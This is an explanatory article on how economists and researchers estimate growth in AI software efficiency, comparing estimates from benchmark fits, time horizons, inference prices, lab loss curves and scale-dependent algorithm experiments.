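# Economic models of algorithmic progress in AI and whether they justify treating software efficiency as contestable

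## What software efficiency is and when an assumption about it is contestable

Software efficiency is the factor by which better algorithms and better data cut the computation needed to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model to a given level of capability. Developers train a model by passing data through a neural network and adjusting the network's numbers to improve its outputs. The model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers often call the growth of software efficiency "algorithmic progress", but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, prefers "software progress" because better data may account for most of the reduction in compute.

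Every forecast of AI capability contains an assumption about how software efficiency will grow. Some forecasters extend the past trend. Others model efficiency growth as depending on the people and computers that work on it. In some of these models, AI systems do part of the work, so progress contributes to further progress. These assumptions lead to very different forecasts, and forecasters disagree about which assumption the evidence supports.

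### Training compute and effective compute

If a developer's training methods need a third of the compute that a baseline year's methods needed for the same capability, the developer's software efficiency, or A, is 3 relative to that year. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP then does what would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods. This product of A and training compute is the run's effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A in the same way, as the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the whole economy, A is the number of effective FLOP that one raw FLOP is worth. A better training method gets more out of the chips a developer already has, while a better chip design helps only with chips the developer has yet to buy.

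On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, models built with the same methods fall roughly on a rising straight line. Better software moves the line to the left, and A is the size of the move. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the line as

C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the slope and b stands for the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb and k stays the same, the compute required for any fixed C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With k = 0.2 and Δb = 0.22, for instance, the factor is exp(1.1), or about 3.

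All this assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. If a new method also makes the line steeper, it saves proportionally more compute on a large run than on a small one, so the value of A depends on the size of the run. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another complication. It greatly reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but as Epoch AI points out, it does not let a developer whose largest run was 10²⁵ FLOP get beyond that level with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

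Developers also spend compute on inference, which means running models after training. Training is a fixed cost, since a developer pays it once and can then copy the finished model, whereas inference costs something at every use. A technique that halves the cost of each answer improves inference efficiency and may leave A unchanged. The separation is imperfect because a developer can let a model reason at length before it answers, which raises its test scores with no extra training compute. An analyst who counts only training compute will count the longer reasoning as a rise in A.

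### Rates of growth and elasticities

Papers report the growth of A in several units. Growth in log points per year is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so if A triples each year, it grows by ln 3, or about 1.10. Dividing ln 2 (0.69) by 1.10 gives the time it takes for the compute required for a fixed capability to halve, which is 0.63 years, or 7.6 months.

| Growth of A per year | Log points per year | Compute required after one year | Halving time |
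|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 67% | 20.5 months |
| 2 times | 0.69 | 50% | 12 months |
| 3 times | 1.10 | 33% | 7.6 months |
| 5 times | 1.61 | 20% | 5.2 months |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 10% | 3.6 months |

Logarithms are convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. If A triples in a year in which training compute doubles, effective compute grows sixfold, or 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79 log points. Logarithms also help prevent a common mistake. If A triples each year, progress "twice as fast" would multiply it by 9 each year, not 6, because doubling the log points squares the growth factor.

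An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more researchers brought 0.5% more discoveries a year, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers would be 0.5. For larger changes a constant elasticity acts as an exponent, so twice as many researchers would make 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as many discoveries. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. (The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is a separate quantity in spite of its name.)

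### Measures of capability

The literature relies on three measures of "the same capability", and the oldest is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as a simple version of A, tracking how much training it takes to match the loss of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers can measure loss precisely, even on tiny models. But few users want text prediction for its own sake, and pretraining loss leaves out what later training stages add.

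The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale. Epoch AI combines them because no single benchmark stays useful for long, as models soon get nearly everything right. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best reproduce the observed scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Benchmarks also differ in how sharply they separate models. Epoch AI estimates that going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, so the index is suitable for studying how capability depends on either.

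The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks, gave AI models the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the time the task took a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's fitted chance of success is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI spends on it. The method can no longer reliably measure very capable models. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Choices of analysis also matter more for these models. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting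 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects that none of these scales has true equal intervals. Progress looks linear in ECI and explosive in time horizon, but Lewis regards the two graphs as essentially the same graph with the vertical axis stretched. If horizon were proportional to capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the horizon, would exceed all previous AI progress combined.

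This objection applies only partly to software efficiency, because A is a ratio of amounts of compute, not of capability. To measure A at one capability level, a researcher only needs to know that two models are equally capable, and stretching the capability axis doesn't change that. The choice of capability measure still matters, since two models with the same loss can have different ECI scores. The spacing of the capability scale also matters when a researcher fits a straight line like the one above or asks how much capability another doubling of A would add.

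### Contestable, uncertain and arbitrary

An assumption about software efficiency is contestable if it meets three tests. Rival estimates or equations must fit the available evidence and still differ. The difference must change a forecast. And public evidence must be unable to settle the matter. (Industrial economists use the word in another sense, for a market whose leader faces a real threat of entry, which in AI raises the question of whether a rival with less compute can catch up through better software.)

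The parallel lines are an example of a contestable assumption. Ho and colleagues assume that the yearly saving in compute is the same at 10²¹ FLOP as at 10²⁵, but say they lack the data to test this in detail. Lines that grow steeper could fit as well. The two versions give different forecasts if training runs stop growing. With parallel lines, new discoveries keep reducing the compute needed as before. But if much of the past saving came from using a few methods at ever larger scale, the saving shrinks. To decide between the two, outsiders would need efficiency measurements at several scales, which Cunningham and colleagues include in a list of data they would like AI companies to publish. The list also includes the training compute of models since 2024 and the split of research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on the last of these.

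Whether an assumption passes the third test depends on who is assessing it and when. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study its internal data to judge how fast its models were improving, then redacted much of the resulting report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader with only the publicly released models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models in the report rule this out. A question can therefore be nearly settled inside a company while it is still open to the public, and a single disclosure can settle it for everyone.

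Many uncertain numbers are not contestable in this sense. Kwa and colleagues report wide error bars on each model's time horizon, mostly because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI. But a harder set of tasks would lower every model's horizon together, so the slope of the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. A forecaster who needs only the slope doesn't have to resolve the uncertainty about individual horizons.

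Other choices, such as the baseline year for A, are arbitrary rather than contestable because no option is wrong. A later baseline divides every value of A by the same constant and doesn't change the growth rate. Similarly, the anchors of 130 and 150 could have been any other pair of numbers. When an assumption is contestable, the evidence may still favor one answer without settling the question.

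People can dispute how fast software efficiency has grown, what caused the growth, and how it responds to research effort. Those who agree on the growth rate may still disagree about the other two. For example, two forecasters might both accept that software efficiency tripled every year for five years, but one credits a research workforce that also grew every year, while the other thinks a constant workforce would have done as well. Their forecasts match while the workforce keeps growing and diverge when it stops. Forecasts also depend on what caused the growth, because new algorithms, better data and larger training runs may not all continue at their past pace. Economists summarise the response to effort in a single number, the returns to research.

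### The case for relying on the trend

Many forecasters would reply that a steady measured trend is a good enough input, whatever produced it. When growth is exponential, even large measurement errors have little effect on forecast dates. Kwa and colleagues argue that their forecast, which has AI systems doing long software tasks in less than a decade, holds even if every measured horizon is wrong by a factor of ten. A tenfold error equals about 3.3 doublings, so if the horizon doubled every six months, the error would move the forecast date by only about 20 months.

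Trend forecasting has also worked fairly well in practice. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the best capability scores up to September 2024, just before models that reason at length arrived. They chose that date as close to the worst possible for a forecast, but the line only slightly underestimated the following year's scores. *GATE* relies on a related claim, that few factors predict AI progress at scale as well as compute adjusted for software, although the paper acknowledges that this single number leaves out the supply of data and any gains that vary with the size of the run. Even Cunningham and colleagues, who study how the trend might break, treat the smooth historical rate as a reasonable benchmark for setting their equations.

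This tolerance covers errors in the level of A but not in its growth rate. A forecaster who assumes that A triples every year when it doubles will overestimate it by a factor of 7.6 after five years, and the gap keeps widening. It is also unclear how steady the trend has been. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration later that year. Lewis suspects that both breaks may come from newer tests that separate reasoning models more sharply. Even a smooth rise in capability would not establish that A rose smoothly, because growing training compute also raised capability.

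The trend is a defensible input to a forecast a year or two ahead that assumes staff, compute and AI's own part in research all keep growing much as they have. It is much less useful for predicting what happens if chips run short or if AI systems take over the research. Ho and colleagues say their extrapolation could fail in either case, and Cunningham and colleagues do not expect the historical rate to hold if AI begins to drive its own improvement. To forecast either case, a forecaster has to assume something about why A grew, and two explanations that fit the same steady past can lead to opposite predictions.

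## How fast software efficiency has grown

Most published estimates of growth in software efficiency fall between 3 and 20 times a year. None of them comes from a direct measurement at the scale of leading models. For that, a developer would have to train a large model with current methods, train others with an earlier year's methods until one matched it, and compare the compute used. This would be expensive and leave the developer with an obsolete model. Researchers instead infer the growth from existing models, using each model's capability, release date and training compute, but companies often keep the compute secret.

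### The cheapest model at a fixed capability

One method tracks how the least training compute used to reach a fixed level of capability has fallen over time. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. Ho and colleagues use it to check their main result, on a capability scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Because few models score exactly the same, they take a band of capability 0.3 units wide and find the first model that falls inside it. Then they select the later models in the band that used less training compute than any before them. If at least three models qualify, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute required.

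Ten capability bands gave usable lines, with a median improvement of about 10 times a year, but the individual results run from 2 to 400. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300 times a year, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7, which overlaps it by two thirds, gives 10. A few models entering or leaving the sample probably changed the slope of the line, since software is unlikely to have improved at such different rates at nearly identical levels of capability.

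Ho and colleagues use GPT-5 and Grok 4 to show how misleading an estimate from two models can be. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for that performance kept falling by a factor of 5 each month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year, which is far faster than anyone thinks software improved.

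The short gap between the releases causes the problem. The compute figures for two models can differ for reasons unrelated to time, such as a wasteful training run or an outsider's bad estimate. The line counts the whole difference as progress and then compounds it. If a compute estimate is wrong by a factor of 2 and the models are a month apart, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096. If they are three years apart, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of only 1.26.

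Comparing models released further apart gives a more believable estimate. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ho uses the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score, and Epoch AI puts the resulting efficiency gain at 2 to 5 times a year. The estimate still relies on one test and one pair of models.

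### Fitting capability to compute and time

The other method separates the effect of better software from the effect of larger training runs. The main estimate in Ho and colleagues uses the equation C = k ln F + b, where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its software. They first estimate the slope k within families of models that share the same algorithms and data and differ only in compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models were suitable, and their average slope was 0.168. With k fixed, they can calculate b for each model from its score and compute. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

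The same calculation can take another form, with the growth of A and F in log points per year:

growth of A = (growth of C ÷ k) − growth of F

Dividing the growth of capability by k gives the growth in effective compute, and subtracting the growth of training compute leaves the growth in software efficiency, A. Suppose that capability rises by 0.6 units a year and training compute by 1.75 log points, or a factor of 5.8, values that roughly reproduce the paper's results. If k is 0.20, as in the Llama 2 family, A grows by 3 − 1.75 = 1.25 log points a year, or a factor of 3.5. If k is 0.12, as in Llama 3.1, A grows by 5 − 1.75 = 3.25 log points a year, or a factor of 26. The paper's estimates for these families are factors of 4 and 20.

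Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from k, which rests on twelve models. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 slope less than the others but cannot explain why it is so low. Part of the reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same body of text, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) point out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The larger models had more parameters but no more data, so their extra compute probably achieved less than it could have.

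Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by METR's time horizon and use Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to estimate how it rises with training compute. To correct for the models' fixed body of training text, they replace each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. They find that 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by 1.19 log points a year, which requires effective compute to grow by about 2.6 log points a year. Subtracting the growth of training compute leaves 1.265 log points a year for software.

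That is about 3.5 times a year, the figure given in the paper, though Epoch AI lists it as 3. The 95% interval is 0.667 to 3.614 log points, or 1.9 to 37 times. Whitfill and colleagues advise caution because they had only two model families. They also inferred the Qwen time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama ones less carefully than METR usually does.

A researcher can also fit all the models at once instead of separating them by family, but the estimate then depends heavily on the equation. Ho and colleagues fit a single line through all the models, with no term for the release date, and got a slope of 0.22. That implies growth of 2.7 or 3.5 times a year, depending on which models count as the frontier. These estimates are probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so the slope for compute includes some of the effect of better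 software. When they added the release date to the equation, the estimate rose to 20 times a year. That equation can separate the two effects in principle, but compute has risen so closely with release date that the data provide little evidence about how much each contributed.

The higher of the two estimates without a date has a 95% interval of 2.6 to 4.8 times, while the estimate with a date has an interval of 7 to 40 times. The intervals don't overlap, although both estimates come from the same collection of models. Each interval covers only random error and assumes that its equation is right, so a reader who sees just one will think the rate is better known than it is.

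### What each estimate covers

The oldest estimate still widely used is that software efficiency triples every year. It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study that related the pretraining loss of 231 language models to their size and date. The study covers 2012 to 2023 and leaves out everything after pretraining, so its estimate is best treated as historical. Its equation also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any date, which is untrue.

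| Estimate | Growth of A per year | Interval or range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%, with updated data) | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 times | 1 to 50 (across Llama families) | Benchmark capability, frontier models, excluding distilled ones |
| Ho and colleagues, fixed capability | 10 times (median) | 2 to 400 (across bands) | Cheapest models in ten capability bands |
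| Ho and colleagues, compute and date together | 20 times | 7 to 40 (95%) | Benchmark capability, one equation for all models |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 1.9 to 37 (95%) | Time horizon on software tasks |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) | Personal best guess, including post-training |

Ho's best guess is a judgment about all the evidence, and he admits it might be different on another day. It is the only figure in the table meant to cover all training compute, including post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. The benchmark and time-horizon studies capture some gains from post-training, because they use scores from finished models. But companies have published little about how much compute those stages use, so outsiders can't work out a reliable trend. Early reasoning models brought a one-off gain of roughly 10 times on some science and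 mathematics tests, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic once informally estimated 3 times a year for post-training as a whole, but gave no reasoning. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a faster rate, 16 to 60 times a year, for reaching a level that an earlier model has already reached.

These rates could be too high, because developers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested this by scoring models separately on benchmarks that AI companies report publicly and on benchmarks they don't. Capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could be due to chance and is small compared with the 0.55 units the frontier gained each year. Such tuning probably explains little of the measured growth, though neither set of benchmarks covers much ordinary work.

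### Evidence from the price of running models

Prices provide a check that doesn't require data on training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell. They multiplied the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that each model processed during a test by the lowest price available at the time. The cost of the whole test matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive to run. They estimated how cost varied with score and date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

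Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold per year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold per year on competition mathematics. These declines reflect cheaper hardware and lower profit margins as well as better software. To limit the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because hosting companies compete to offer the same model, its price should stay close to the cost of running it. For these models, the cost fell 4.6-fold per year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold per year on competition mathematics.

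The last step removes the gains from hardware. Gundlach and colleagues assume the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, so they multiply 4.6 and 4.7 by 0.7. This gives a factor of 3.2 a year for science questions (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3 for mathematics (1.4 to 7.9). But their source for hardware prices describes a 30% improvement in performance per dollar. On that reading, they should divide by 1.3 instead, which gives 3.5 and 3.6.

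The choice of models makes a bigger difference. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just the best value at each date, they found no fall in the hardware-adjusted cost of a given science score. They explain that many developers aim for other things, such as speed. That is a fair reason to leave those models out when measuring the best available methods, but it means that the figure of 3 describes the best-value models and not the typical one. The pace also varies with difficulty. Before any adjustment, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

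*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates of efficiency growth and gives inference prices half the weight, noting that they agree with the rate for pretraining. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the two rates measure different things. The cost of running a model depends on its size, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that size grows roughly with the square root of training compute. If better methods cut the training compute for some capability by a factor of 9, the model would be about a third of the size and cost about a third as much to run. By this reasoning, a threefold yearly fall in inference costs would correspond to ninefold yearly growth in A. The link between the two rates weakens if developers train small models for longer or find faster ways to run the same model. Prices therefore support growth of several times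 a year but can't distinguish threefold growth from tenfold.

### The laboratories' own figures

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures this loss on internal code that the models have not seen in training. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major mathematical results. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

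In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. He also reports two doubts about this curve. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this, which could distort the comparison, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only in small part to AI doing the research.

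A loss curve alone isn't enough to calculate the growth rate of A, because more compute also lowers the loss and OpenAI's curve doesn't show how much compute each run used.

Anthropic supplied some of this missing information two weeks later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train; outsiders had usually overestimated their training compute.

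Kaplan gives no yearly rate, but the statement sets a rough lower limit on the growth of A. If software accounts for more than half of the growth in effective compute, measured in log points, then A has grown faster than training compute. For a company whose training runs grew fourfold each year, A would have to grow more than fourfold a year, which is above the historical figure of threefold. The remark about compute also suggests that outside estimates may be too low for recent years, because outsiders who overestimate the growth in compute underestimate the growth of A by the same factor. Kaplan has seen the data, but others can't check the claim. Anthropic also has a stake in it, since it wants regulators to lower the amount of compute at which their rules apply.

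Kaplan mainly argues that pretraining loss misses much of the progress. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the figures from his charts, which show each model's loss beside its score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

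| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI, with almost the same loss. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the behavior that led to good results is strengthened. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. An analyst who measured A by loss would conclude that software had not improved between GPT-4o and o3.

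An analyst who used AECI and counted only pretraining compute would make the opposite mistake, crediting software with gains that came partly from reinforcement learning. That training also takes compute, and OpenAI has not said how much it used for o1 and o3.

In 2026 the two measures diverged in the other direction. 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since the start of the year, while capability scores had not sped up nearly as much. No fixed rule converts loss into capability scores, so the loss-based figure of 3 times a year and the higher benchmark-based figures could both be right about the same models.

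### Agreement and disagreement

In all the training estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a large factor every year. These estimates are not independent, because Ho and colleagues and Whitfill and colleagues both use Epoch AI's compute figures and the Llama 3.1 models. But inference prices, which come from a separate source, also suggest rapid efficiency gains, as does Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models.

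The estimates differ on whether software efficiency, A, grows by a factor nearer 3 or nearer 10 each year. Over three years, A would grow 27-fold at the lower rate and 1,000-fold at the higher one. Part of the gap may be because the estimates cover different periods. Ho and colleagues find that the growth of frontier capability accelerated in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If their average slope of 0.168 applies and training compute grew by 1.75 log points a year throughout, A would have grown about 1.4-fold a year before that date and about 10-fold a year after it, so a single rate of 6 would not fit either period.

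This arithmetic gives an implausible result for the most recent models. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Zvi Mowshowitz gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3). If capability on the scale used by Ho and colleagues also rose twice as fast, the equation would imply that A grows several hundredfold a year. Much more likely, the slope fitted to Llama models no longer applies to models that rely so heavily on reinforcement learning.

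The growth rate is contestable on present evidence. Different methods give different rates from much the same data, and the choice between 3 and 10 times a year changes a three-year forecast by a factor of 37. The range would narrow if companies published the compute used for each recent model, with reinforcement learning counted separately, but they have not. Until they do, a forecast should use a range at least as wide as Ho's 2 to 50 times a year.

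## New algorithms, better data and larger training runs as sources of the gains

If software efficiency increased tenfold every year, it rose about a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model released almost six years later. Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two models have such similar designs. Both are Transformers, the type of neural network that has dominated language modelling since its invention in 2017. DeepSeek-V3 has several refinements, but it is hard to see how the gains from these could multiply to a million.

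Ho thinks much better training data and larger training runs also explain much of the gain. Some of developers' methods save proportionally more compute on larger runs, so part of the measured progress came from spending more on compute.

### Parallel and diverging scaling curves

Most economic models use the same efficiency factor, A, for training runs of every size. This amounts to assuming that the scaling curves for the old and new methods, which plot capability against the logarithm of training compute, are parallel. Under this assumption, a developer gets the whole saving as soon as it adopts the new method, and later growth in compute adds nothing to A.

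Suppose instead that the new line is steeper. The two lines then cross at some amount of compute F*, where the methods are equally good. For a run of size F, the saving is

saving = (F / F*)^(k₂/k₁ − 1)

where k₁ and k₂ are the slopes of the old and new lines. If the new line is 25% steeper and the lines cross at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the new method saves a factor of 10 at 10²² FLOP and a factor of 100 at 10²⁶. Below 10¹⁸ it is worse than the old method. A developer who adopts it at 10²² and then scales up to 10²⁶ will see A rise tenfold without inventing anything. This is a scale-dependent improvement.

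### Experiments on small models

Epoch AI's 2024 study implied that software efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions could account for this gain. They trained their own models, which let them change one thing at a time.

They started with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a system to measure its contribution. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a pretraining loss of 5.3.

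| Change to the training method | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| Adjusting parameters with the AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Encoding word positions by rotation instead of with fixed waves | 1.44 times |
| Using the SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 times |
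| Changing the schedule for the size of adjustments | Under 1.05 times |

If the separately measured gains from four components multiplied, a modern Transformer would need 3.55 times less compute than a 2017-style one, but the measured difference was only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern system work well together, so putting one old part into it does more harm than that part did in its original system.

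They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language models before 2017, and found that the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. They did not test better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, or networks that use only some of their parameters at a time. Adding rough estimates for these from other studies brought the total to a factor of about 76 and left a factor of 290 unexplained.

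An earlier study, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), found a similar pattern. In tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three widely used improvements together gave a 3.5-fold saving. The паper also puts the gain from the Transformer itself at 10 to 50 times on large runs, a figure taken from other research.

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each type:

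loss − 1.9 = a × F^(−α)

Here F is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α, which determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the same algebra as before, the Transformer's saving grows as F^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about F^0.39, so every tenfold increase in its compute multiplies the saving by about 2.4. The 2017-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements moved the line without changing its slope much.

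The paper has since been revised, and its numbers have changed:

| Compute used by the Transformer | Saving over the LSTM, first version | Saving over the LSTM, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3 times | 7.9 times |
| About 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26 times | 29 times |
| Typical of 2017 (extrapolated) | 91 times | 77 times |
| Recent large runs, with all improvements (extrapolated) | Over 20,000 times at 10²³ FLOP | 3,360 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |

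The second scale-dependent improvement was a correction to how developers divided their compute. With a fixed budget, they can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. An influential 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and others recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", which introduced the Chinchilla model, found that model size and training text should grow about equally. The older advice wastes little compute on small runs but becomes steadily more wasteful as runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, provided that developers had followed the older advice, which is unclear for many models.

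In the revised estimate, the total gain of 3,360 times is the product of 352 for the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7 for the corrected allocation and about 2.6 for everything else. Because these factors multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain. Together with the corrected allocation, the other scale-dependent change, it accounts for 88%.

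This makes the growth rate of A depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers that differ only in size, with compute growing at its historical rate. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The growth rate is independent of the baseline only if the lines are parallel.

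### Extrapolating across five orders of magnitude

The largest LSTM in the experiments had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter. Training it took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The figure of 3,360 is an extrapolation to runs about 100,000 times larger, and it assumes that both curves keep the same shape up to that scale.

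Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the slopes. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP and made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, that is between 1.75 and 2.6 times a year. The yearly rate is therefore less sensitive to this change than the total, but the range of totals is wide for a study meant to explain where a particular total came from.

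An error of 25% is plausible. The statistical uncertainty in each exponent is at most 0.001, but it covers only the fit to these runs. Other researchers' exponents for Transformers range from 0.092 to 0.154, depending on the data and methods. LSTMs may also scale better than they did in these experiments, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. On the other hand, all the models trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and longer passages would probably have favored the Transformer.

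On the revised curves, going from 1.3 × 10²² to 10²³ FLOP would only about double the total gain, to around 6,600. The first version's figure for 10²³ FLOP was more than three times as large, and the difference came from changes to the experiments and analysis.

The evidence is better nearer to the measured range. The extrapolated 77-fold saving for 2017 is close to the 60-fold saving that Epoch AI attributed to the Transformer in its 2024 study. Researchers who compared LSTMs and Transformers on speech also found that Transformers had the steeper curve. The Transformer is therefore likely a scale-dependent improvement, but its exact advantage on today's largest runs is unknown, and nobody has a commercial reason to train an LSTM that large to measure it.

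The paper may also have misclassified some improvements. It assigns a constant factor of 2 to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from this design keeps growing with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20 times at only 10²⁰. If either is right, scale-dependent methods account for even more of past progress.

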